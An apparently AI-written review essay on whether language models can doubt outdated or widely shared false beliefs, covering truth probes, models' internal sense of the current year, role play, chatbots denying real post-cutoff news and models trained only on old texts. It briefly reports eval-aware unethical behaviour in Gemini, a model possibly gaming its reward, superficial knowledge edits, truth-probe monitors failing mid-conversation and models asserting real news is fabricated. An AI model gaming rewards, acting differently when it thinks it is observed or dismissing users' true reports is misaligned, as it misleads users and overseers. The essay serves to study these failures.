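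Real text differs from these problems because true claims about the world usually fit with many other facts, while false ones often don't. Even so, more pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to prefer truth to plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During pretraining, the models moved back and forth between following what was true and following what sounded true, rather than improving steadily.

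A mistaken scientific theory is much more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than like random errors, because its supporters apply it the same way everywhere. To test whether a model could doubt such a theory after a warning, a researcher would need an error that the whole training corpus shared and that someone has since discovered.

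## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers do not always reveal what it has stored, so some researchers measure its internal activity directly, or change that activity and observe the effects.

### Probes and interventions

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in each of its layers. To build a probe for truth, a researcher records the activations h at one layer for hundreds of true and false statements and fits a formula such as

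P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. The researcher then checks whether the probe can sort statements that it was not fitted to.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray, even though people don't use their bones to remember how old they are. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between having information and using it well established.

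To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. One method is to run the model on two prompts that name different years and copy part of the activity from the first run into the second. If that part carries the year and the model relies on it, the second answer should change as if its prompt had named the first year. As a control, researchers copy the activity along a randomly chosen direction, which should have little effect. In another method, called a knockout, they block part of the model and measure how much the answer changes.

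### Two versions of the current year

A model that treats its training text as current should also have an estimate of the current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured that estimate in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

In the first task, which tested verb tense, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They repeated this for other years, and took the model's current year to be the first one for which the past tense was less probable. Across 13 base models, the result differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An earlier method, based on which version of a text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

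The models seem to learn this from how often each year appears with each tense. OLMo 2, an open model, is pretrained in two stages on different text. The verb-tense year of its smallest version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting the tenses that follow "In [year] there" in the training text gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

The other task was to name the year when asked directly, in ten different prompts. The small OLMo 2 base model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts. A base model can therefore use tenses that fit its cutoff but answer inconsistently when asked for the year.

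The researchers then looked for the mechanisms in a larger OLMo 2 model. For verb tense, they found a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year, across layers 4 to 22. Copying its value from a prompt about another year changed the tense to fit that year. Random directions had no such effect, and the method found nothing in a model with random weights. In the early layers the direction also responded to four-digit numbers in sums, so it starts out representing numbers that look like years.

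For the stated year, knockouts found no mechanism common to all the prompts. The most influential token was often just the first one, even when it had nothing to do with time. Failing to find a common mechanism doesn't prove that there is none, but attempts to change the year provide stronger evidence that the two are separate. The researchers made these attempts on versions of the small model:

| Method | Stated year | Verb-tense year |
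|---|---|---|
| Naming a year in the system prompt (351 years from 1900 to 2250) | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Finetuning on text with all years shifted (8 target years) | Within 1 year of every target | Correct for one target |
| Editing the weights to change the stated year (8 target years) | Correct for every target | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the weights to change verb tense (8 target years) | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within 6 years of every target |

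The 94.6% comes from a model finetuned with a system prompt that named the year. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% for the stated year and 1.4% for verb tense. Finetuning on shifted text moved the year implied by verb tense fairly close to targets of 2041 and 2058, but left it at about 2020 when the target was 1988 or 2223.

Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-9B always repeated the year given in its system prompt, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did best, at 53.3%. Disbelief can explain only part of the mismatch. Many of the years were absurd, such as 1900, and a model could reasonably repeat such a date without accepting it as true. But finetuning on the shifted data also failed to make the small model's verb tense match 2005 or 2008.

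The AGM theory of belief revision treats a belief as a single sentence, but these models seem to represent the current year in several places, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. A model with a 2023 cutoff might therefore accept that it is 2030 and still continue "In 2027 there" with "will be".

The researchers also tested stored facts by asking the small and larger OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older one 81% of the time. After finetuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the up-to-date answer 25% of the time.

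Edits to other facts can also seem more successful than they are. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that edited models performed almost perfectly on conventional tests even though the edits were superficial.

### When a truth probe reverses

A probe's readings can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, looked for a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each one with both possible answers, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones.

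The researchers' first version of the probe began to classify false answers as factual when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Apparently, it had learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to classify answers by whether they were true, whatever the instructions were.

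They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion of whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. For each set of questions, they calculated

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer).

The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, so the probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

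| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The answer key marks as true the claim that Gemma is not conscious, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is a clearer case. The 12B version of Gemma showed similar reversals, but the 4B version changed little.

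The reversal also appeared when the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. With no earlier conversation, pushing the activations in a particular direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. A safety monitor that relied on a fixed truth direction could therefore make mistakes in the conversations where it was most needed.

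### A change of belief or a change of role

Gemma may have come to believe what the conversation said about chakras, or it may have been playing a character who believed it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that all dialogue with a model is best understood as role play. On their account, the model is a simulator with no beliefs of its own. It can produce many characters, and each new line of the conversation narrows down which one it is playing. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object. If the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one.

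They also apply the idea to outdated knowledge. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and now names France, the 2018 winner, as the champion. A knowledgeable person would know the right answer or admit to not knowing. But one would expect the model's answer from a simulator playing a knowledgeable person in 2018. Later work has developed the account. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a theory in which post-training selects and refines an assistant character from the many that a model learns in pretraining.

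Three of the results from Lampinen and colleagues support the role-play explanation. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings flipped each time the speaker changed. A reasoner responding to evidence would be unlikely to change its mind with every change of speaker. Science fiction stories containing similar material had much less effect on the readings than conversations did. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the readings moved back towards the facts.

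That last reversal was only partial, and a model that had changed its mind might also respond to criticism. The researchers took their readings after the model answered, so they could not check whether the direction had caused the answer. They also tested only a few conversations.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a more direct test. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested it on false claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

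Finetuning the model on 300 in-character answers made it play the part convincingly but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model assert one of these beliefs and then asked whether it was sure, it stood by the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims from the same era. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character, so breaking character doesn't fully explain the withdrawals.

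More intensive character training raised the probe score by 0.124 and the rate of defending the false beliefs to 62.3%. The researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly more generally. In these models, the score for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The figures are not directly comparable because these claims differ from the historical characters' beliefs, but they suggest that some training changes more than the role a model plays.

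The two studies appear to conflict, since role play reversed the probe's readings in one and barely moved them in the other. Their probes and topics differed, and a long conversation may establish a role more firmly than a short description of a character. So far, role play seems able to change a probe's truth readings but doesn't always do so. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may also track how plausible or coherent a statement is.

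On the role-play account, a model could suppose that its background knowledge is false by playing someone who thinks so. But a model that expresses doubt may be playing a cautious assistant, which makes doubt harder to identify. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan argues that a simple chatbot lacks belief in the fullest sense because it cannot compare its words with the world and correct them. This argument, like the one by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, is weaker when applied to a model that can search the web or run experiments.

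### Why a revision can spread too far

The current year was hard to revise because a change in one place did not reach others. Revising one belief can also change others that should have stayed the same. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) suggest that this happens because a model compresses vast amounts of text into a limited number of weights, and saves space by handling similar cases with the same internal component, which they call a lifted state.

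In simplified form, they write a model's activity on an input as

h = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + r,

where φ₁ is what the first component contributes, a₁ is how strongly the input activates it, and r is everything else. Suppose two inputs activate the first component with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. Any change to φ₁ then affects both almost equally. To revise its answer to only one of them, the model has to make the inputs activate the component differently, or compensate somewhere else.

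Park and Choi tested the idea with numbers up to 1,000. Models first learned to label multiples of 2 and 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative", without seeing any multiples of 4. They generally extended the positive label to multiples of 4, which fits the rule for even numbers. The models then saw multiples of 4 labeled negative, along with more examples of the old groups with their old labels. Most learned the exception, but they also began to mislabel other even numbers. Accuracy fell less on multiples of 5. The same pattern appeared under two kinds of finetuning and when the examples were only in the prompt.

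This fits the hypothesis, but Park and Choi did not look for the shared components inside the models. The comparison with multiples of 5 is also less informative than it seems, because they left out numbers that belonged to more than one group. Every remaining multiple of 5 ended in 5 and was easy to tell from a multiple of 4. The models may have confused the even numbers because they looked alike.

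If the hypothesis is right, exceptions to rules that otherwise work would be hardest for a model to revise. Learning that Starmer has left office should change its answer about who lives at 10 Downing Street, but not about who was prime minister in 2025. The model has to work out which answers should change, and a general rule about British politics is not enough to determine that.

### Looking for "this is only what my training said"

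An internal marker for claims that rest only on training would help a model question its background knowledge. To have one, the model would first need to distinguish what it remembers from what it has just read. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a probe to detect this difference. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether each model already knew them. When a model knew a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to answer from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to answer from the passage.

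On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the probe scored up to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so wording revealed some of the answers but not most. When the researchers paired facts a model could already recall with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not simply detecting that a passage was there. When a question required a model's memory but the model relied on a misleading passage, its error rate rose by up to about 70%.

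It is harder to tell whether an answer came from memory or context when the two agree, because the answer is the same either way. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' activity with and without a document in the context. The difference helped show whether the document had been in the training data. The method ranked a document from the training data above one from outside it with a probability of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. But a model can have seen a document in training and still take the answer from its context, and the researchers stress that their method cannot certify the source of any single answer.

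Most of what a model remembers is true, so knowing that a claim came from memory gives it little reason to doubt the claim. A marker for memories that are likely to be wrong would be more useful. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) came closest to finding one in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They collected 1,342 facts about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something, and trained probes to detect which had changed since a model's cutoff. On facts left out of the probes' training, the probes ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one with a probability of 0.83 to 0.95 across six models. Methods based on a model's uncertainty, or on probes for correctness, scored 0.49 to 0.57.

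Facts are more likely to have changed in questions about later years, so a probe could do well just by detecting the year. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the figures above only from questions about years after the cutoff. They also gave the same question to two models, one trained before the answer changed and one trained after. The probe for the earlier model nearly always gave the higher score.

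A model cannot store news of an event that happened after its training text ends, so the probe must be detecting something else, perhaps early reports of the change, how long someone had held the post, or how often such posts get a new holder. That information would still be useful, since the calculation about British prime ministers also used past turnover to estimate doubt. But the models did not seem to act on it in normal use. The signal was too weak to affect their choice between past and present office-holders unless the researchers artificially amplified it.

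Nobody has yet found an internal marker that identifies a claim as resting only on training and that a model uses to adjust its confidence. Brink and colleagues and Elbadry and colleagues used outside probes for detection, and neither team tested its probe on mistakes that every writer shares. There is no obvious way to find such mistakes with a truth probe, since its labels may contain them too.

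## What deployed chatbots do with dates and news after their training

People use a chatbot for months after its training ends, so they often mention events that its training text could not have covered. The model then has to work out whether its information is out of date or the user is mistaken. Several deployed chatbots have wrongly concluded that the user was mistaken, in some cases after seeing good evidence that the user was right.

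### The year that Gemini would not accept

In a 2025 forum thread titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, programmers described the problem in Google's Gemini 2.5. The model gave the date as spring 2024 in Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, but gave the right date in the consumer app. When one user shared a security camera picture, the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user played along and eventually persuaded it that the messages were coming from the future. The model kept its date of April 2024 by accepting that someone in 2025 could write to it, much like the drastic adjustments that Quine said can preserve any statement.

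The best-known case involves the next version, Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, tried it on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. When he told it the date, it answered that he was trying to trick it. He showed it articles and images, and it said he had faked them with AI. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account, in which the model argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed the "dead giveaways".

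Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. When he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines he had shown it, confirmed them and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, gives the model's replies.

It was reasonable for the model to trust pages it had fetched more than pages a stranger had picked out. But it also reported signs of forgery in Karpathy's thumbnails, when it could have just withheld judgment. The thumbnails were genuine, so the model must have assumed they were fake and read the signs into them.

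### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. About eight hours after the raid began, WIRED magazine asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default version of each. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports the results:

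| Chatbot | Knowledge cutoff | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | September 2024 | "That didn't happen"; Maduro is still in power |
| Perplexity | Unknown | No credible reporting supports the question; Maduro is president "as of late 2025" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | Had no information about it, then searched and summarised the news from 10 sources |
| Gemini 3 | January 2025 | Confirmed the attack and explained the background, citing 15 sources |

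Claude and ChatGPT both lacked information about the event at first. Claude replied that it had not happened "as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", which was true, and then looked for newer information. ChatGPT did not give the date of its information and attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

WIRED called ChatGPT's answer "expected behavior" for a model with an old cutoff. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the automatic system that decides when to search. They called the failure a product defect because AI companies advertise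 up-to-date answers.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offers another explanation for the improvement. He found the problem gone a couple of hours after WIRED's test and inferred that OpenAI's staff had patched it by hand. If so, the patch did not work for every question about the event. In a test published by 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT found reports of the capture but described them as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. This fits the Tow Center's view that small differences in a question can change how a chatbot handles it, but it also shows that a chatbot can doubt an event even after finding reports of it.

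Marcus blames language models themselves, which he thinks lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. Claude's answer counts against the strongest version of this claim, because Claude also relied on a language model with an old cutoff and revised its account within a single reply.

### True events treated as fiction

A chatbot can give the right answer and still treat the facts as unreal. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports an example from February 2026, found in the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displays alongside its answers. Asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, however, it had noted that the news stories were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and had written that this "screams alternate reality or satire to me".

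Other questions produced similar reasoning. When asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real, as speculative future models. When asked about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it, then planned to answer as though the results were real.

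In these cases Gemini worked on the assumption that it was 2026 but kept its view that it was not. Its answers were usually reasonable, so the main problem was wasted effort. The consequences could be worse in a task with many steps, because a model that believes the news is fictional may return to its old assumptions when it has to act on its own.

ChatGPT was still making the simpler mistake on 22 April 2026, when it denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, according to Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*. The user pointed out that Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, and ChatGPT repeated the denial.

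None of these reports shows how common such failures are. People post the conversations that amuse or annoy them, and rarely the ones in which a chatbot accepts the date. WIRED's comparison is better evidence because it asked all four chatbots the same question on the same morning, but only once each. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version of Gemini 3 than the one Google released. Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

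### Possible causes

A missing or wrong date is the simplest explanation. Karpathy suspected that his version of Gemini had a "stale" system prompt, meaning that the instructions Google places before the conversation were out of date. The difference between AI Studio and the consumer app also supports this explanation, although one forum user noted that the app gives the model tools for looking up the date. But the prompt in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gave the date as 12 February 2026, and Gemini took that as further support for its theory that it was being tested. The Stanford experiments on models' two internal notions of the year also suggest that a date in the prompt may change what a model says without changing everything that depends on the date.

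Training against deception may also contribute. Developers want a model to reject false premises and to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guessed that such training had made Gemini more likely to treat strange news as false. This is plausible because invented claims are much easier to produce in bulk than surprising true ones, and a model trained mostly on invented ones would learn that surprising claims are usually false.

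The clearest evidence for this kind of cause concerns a filter at Perplexity, not a model. A company spokesperson told WIRED that the system had classified the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. No one has published a comparison of Gemini or ChatGPT with and without training against deception, so the role of that training in their mistakes is a guess.

Gemini's suspicion of being tested appears directly in its reasoning. The suspicion is sometimes correct, because developers test models in invented settings. In *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, researchers at Google DeepMind used a second model to find cases in which Gemini's reasoning clearly treated a test scenario as simulated or fictional. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those cases as it did overall. These results give little support to the idea, raised as a joke by two readers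 of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, that an AI system that always suspects a test will always behave well.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced its answer. Gemini may have mentioned a test to explain dates that looked wrong, in which case its mistake about the date led to the suspicion rather than resulting from it.

### What a model can infer about today's date

A model can estimate the date before anyone tells it. Suppose companies release models 6 to 12 months after their training cutoffs, with every delay equally likely, and people use each model evenly over the following 18 months. The average delay is 9 months, and the average conversation takes place 9 months after release, so the average gap between cutoff and conversation is 18 months.

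Gemini 3 has a cutoff of January 2025. If the cutoff is the end of that month, these assumptions give a 12% probability that a conversation takes place in 2025, 66% for 2026 and 22% for 2027. The probability for 2024 is zero because that year ended before the cutoff. For a model with a cutoff at the end of June or later, the probability for the cutoff year is also zero. The probability that a conversation takes place in the cutoff year, averaged over all possible cutoff dates, is only about 3%.

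The result depends on how soon a model comes out after its cutoff and how long people use it. Claude Fable 5.1 came out only two or three months after its cutoff of June 2026. If a model with a cutoff at the end of June came out at the end of August and people used it for only six months, two-thirds of its conversations would take place in the cutoff year. A model should therefore spread its credence over several dates. It should also lean towards later ones, because its training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff, which makes the cutoff seem earlier than it is.

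A user's statement of the date should then be strong evidence. If users say it is 2025 in 99% of the conversations where that is true and 1% of those where it is not, then by Bayes' rule such a statement should raise the model's credence that it is 2025 from 12% to about 93%.

Gemini 3 behaved as if its initial credence had been much lower. A model that gives a true report a credence of only 5% has odds of 19 to 1 against it. How much it should raise that credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the report is true than if it is false.

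| Credence after the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 |
| 80% | 76 |
| 95% | 361 |
| 99% | 1,881 |

The 99-to-1 statement in the previous example would raise this model's estimate to 84%. The estimate would stay below 50% only if it were calculated with a much higher rate of false dates from users than that ratio implies.

More articles from the same user may add little evidence, since someone willing to forge one might forge ten. Suppose half of the users with a true story would paste in convincing articles when challenged, and 1% of those with a false story would paste in convincing fakes. The likelihood ratio is then 50, however many articles there are, which raises the model's probability that the story is true from 5% to about 72%. Reports that the model finds for itself are closer to independent. If each is five times as likely to turn up when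 the story is true, two of them raise the probability from 5% to 57%, and four raise it to 97%. This helps to explain why searching convinced the model after Karpathy's screenshots had failed to.

Another mistake in the Maduro question is to treat the absence of a report of the raid in GPT-5.1's training text as evidence against the raid. The text ended in September 2024, so it would not include a report of a raid in January 2026 whether or not one took place. The absence of a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

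The model had good reason to think such a raid unlikely in advance. But people seldom ask why something happened if it didn't. If the model gave the capture a prior probability of 0.1%, and the question was 1,000 times as likely to come up if the capture had happened, the question alone would raise that probability to about 50%. The model should then have searched or said that it did not know.

### Dates, searches and written rules

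Putting the date in the system prompt takes almost no effort and gives the model a fact it cannot get from its weights. However, developers find it harder to compare test results when the prompt changes every day. Gemini's reasoning in February also shows that a bare date can look like part of a fictional scenario.

A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested that Google tell the model during training that its knowledge will eventually be months out of date, and that search results will then seem as surprising as the news would to someone who had spent those months in a cave. The commenter also suggested training small sets of extra weights for different periods and switching to a new set each month. The commenter reported no tests of either idea, but the first directly addresses the mistake in Gemini's reasoning by giving the model an ordinary explanation for unfamiliar news.

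Chatbots can find recent news by searching, but CJR explains that companies don't have them search for every question because it is slow and expensive. A chatbot can be quite sure of its answer and still have reason to check. If wrongly denying a major event does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary search, searching is worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong is above 1%. A model that assigns a 5% probability to a report of such an event should therefore search. Perplexity's fraud filter instead gave fewer resources to a question because it looked suspicious. The company says it has since taken steps to prevent similar errors.

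Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, asks Claude to be "calibrated", to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", and to acknowledge a lack of knowledge when it is relevant. The section on honesty does not mention dates or training cutoffs, but Claude's opening reply about Maduro followed the general advice there.

A rule that models report their confidence honestly cannot correct misplaced confidence. If a model is 99% sure that Maduro is still in power, it follows the rule by saying so. Anthropic recognises in the same document that models may come out of training with mistaken beliefs, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". Its answer is to keep humans able to notice and correct such errors.

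The constitution is relevant to what Gemini did in February, although it doesn't apply to Google's models. Under it, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, and its final answer should not contradict its completed reasoning. Claude may answer within an assumed framework if the context makes the assumption clear, as when someone asks what a tarot card means. A user who asks who leads the Department of War doesn't know that the model regards the answer as part of a story, so a Claude model that did the same as Gemini would fall short of the standard.

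OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the early 2025 edition, including guidelines to express uncertainty, state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. When ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, it expressed no uncertainty and did not state its assumption that nothing had changed since its cutoff, so it fell short of the first two guidelines.

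### Believing false pages

A chatbot that trusts whatever it finds online will make the opposite mistake. The columnist Andres Oppenheimer reported in the *Miami Herald* on an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In the audit, ten leading chatbots gave false responses on news topics 35% of the time in the year ending August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The increase does not by itself show that searching was to blame, because a chatbot that declined fewer questions would also repeat more falsehoods, even if the pages it read were no worse.

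Slocum and colleagues' simulated web searches showed that false results can mislead an ordinary model too. Making Gemini less suspicious of search results would have helped it accept news from 2026, but could also have made it easier to fool.

The number of websites carrying a report is not a reliable sign that it is true, because fifteen sites may all have copied one invented story. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can still sway models. In its constitution, Anthropic mentions that it might give Claude more specific guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability.

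An audit that counted only the falsehoods a chatbot repeated would give a perfect score to one that denied every surprising report, including the report of Maduro's capture.

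## Models trained on old texts and models given altered physics

To test whether a model can doubt a mistake shared by every writer in its training data, researchers can train one only on old texts, so that it knows the science of that period but none of the later corrections. They can also put a current model in a simulated world with different physical laws, so that some of what it knows about physics is wrong there.

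### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test using old texts. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said in February 2026 that a system that could do this would have artificial general intelligence.

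By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. He had used that principle to predict that the sun bends passing starlight. A model trained on everything in print by then would therefore start with several of the main ideas of general relativity. It would still have to give up the assumption that space and time are flat, and find equations to replace Newton's law of gravity. Examiners could check how much bending its theory predicts, since Einstein calculated 0.83 arcseconds in 1911 and general relativity predicts about 1.75.

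Nobody can run this test on a modern model, because its training data includes many descriptions of general relativity. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. The remaining knowledge can also be hard to spot. A modern model asked which of Newton's assumptions looked weakest in 1911 could use its training on later physics to pick the one that failed, then justify the choice in the language of 1911.

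### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla tried a smaller version of the test with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave the model experimental observations and classical assumptions, and asked which assumption must be wrong.

One topic was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a continuous wave, so a brighter light should knock out faster electrons. In fact, a brighter light only knocks out more of them, and their speed depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets. The most energy an electron can leave with is

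K = hf − W,

where f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of blue light carries about 2.8 electronvolts, so electrons leave with up to 0.5. A packet of red light carries only about 1.8, so red light knocks out no electrons, however bright it is.

As in the AGM theory of belief revision, the model has to choose which belief to give up. But the prompt includes the observations and a statement that one of the assumptions is wrong, so it tests how a model revises its beliefs, not whether the model would have begun to doubt the wave theory by itself.

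Even with this help, GPT-1900 favoured classical concepts, and extra training on physics texts strengthened this tendency. Felin and Holweg predicted much the same of their imagined model from 1633. One would also expect it from Kuhn's account of science, since more physics texts from before 1900 add support for the established theory but no rival to it.

Hla then trained the model on contradictions with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists evidence for the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies, and radioactive decay. It reports a score of 0.58 on a physics test without explaining the scale, and refers readers to a later version that did better. The training led to some partial successes on the photoelectric effect.

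Hla has doubts about how much these successes show. A modern model judged the answers, and because its training covered the right answer, it may have read that answer into vague sentences. The model that wrote the answers may have learned to game the reward, for instance by rejecting whichever assumption sounded most old-fashioned. It may also have learned to use the right words without understanding them.

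A numerical question could help settle the last of these doubts. Suppose the examiner says that packets of light with energies of 2.8 and 3.3 electronvolts release electrons with energies of up to 0.5 and 1.0 electronvolts, respectively, and asks about packets of 4.0 electronvolts. A model that understood Einstein's explanation would answer 1.7 electronvolts. The examiner could make the question fair to a model trained on texts up to 1900 by stating it in terms of frequencies and leaving out the word "packet".

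### Larger models from 1913 and 1930

Two larger models followed in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English text written between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues chose that date because American copyright on such works has expired.

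All three models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events before their cutoffs, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some correct information not in the question. They also tested the base models on difficult multiple-choice questions from school science, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Earlier events recalled (best version) | School science |
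|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | Not tested | 51.6% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to TypewriterLM, because the science questions are in modern English. When the researchers rewrote a different test, on everyday situations, in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Still, a model that does no better than guessing at school science could hardly come up with a replacement for classical physics, so its failure to do so is little evidence about whether text can teach a model to question its assumptions.

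### Surprise at the future

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is the number of bits of surprise per byte of text:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes.

An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description 2^10, or about 1,000, times less probable. Talkie's surprisal increased for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of three models trained on old texts, while the surprisal of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, was about the same for events from every period.

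The increase shows mainly that the models lack information about the future. It does not show how much of the future they could have predicted, because descriptions of later events also contain unfamiliar names and words. To test foresight, researchers could pair each real event with an invented event of the same kind and date, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability to.

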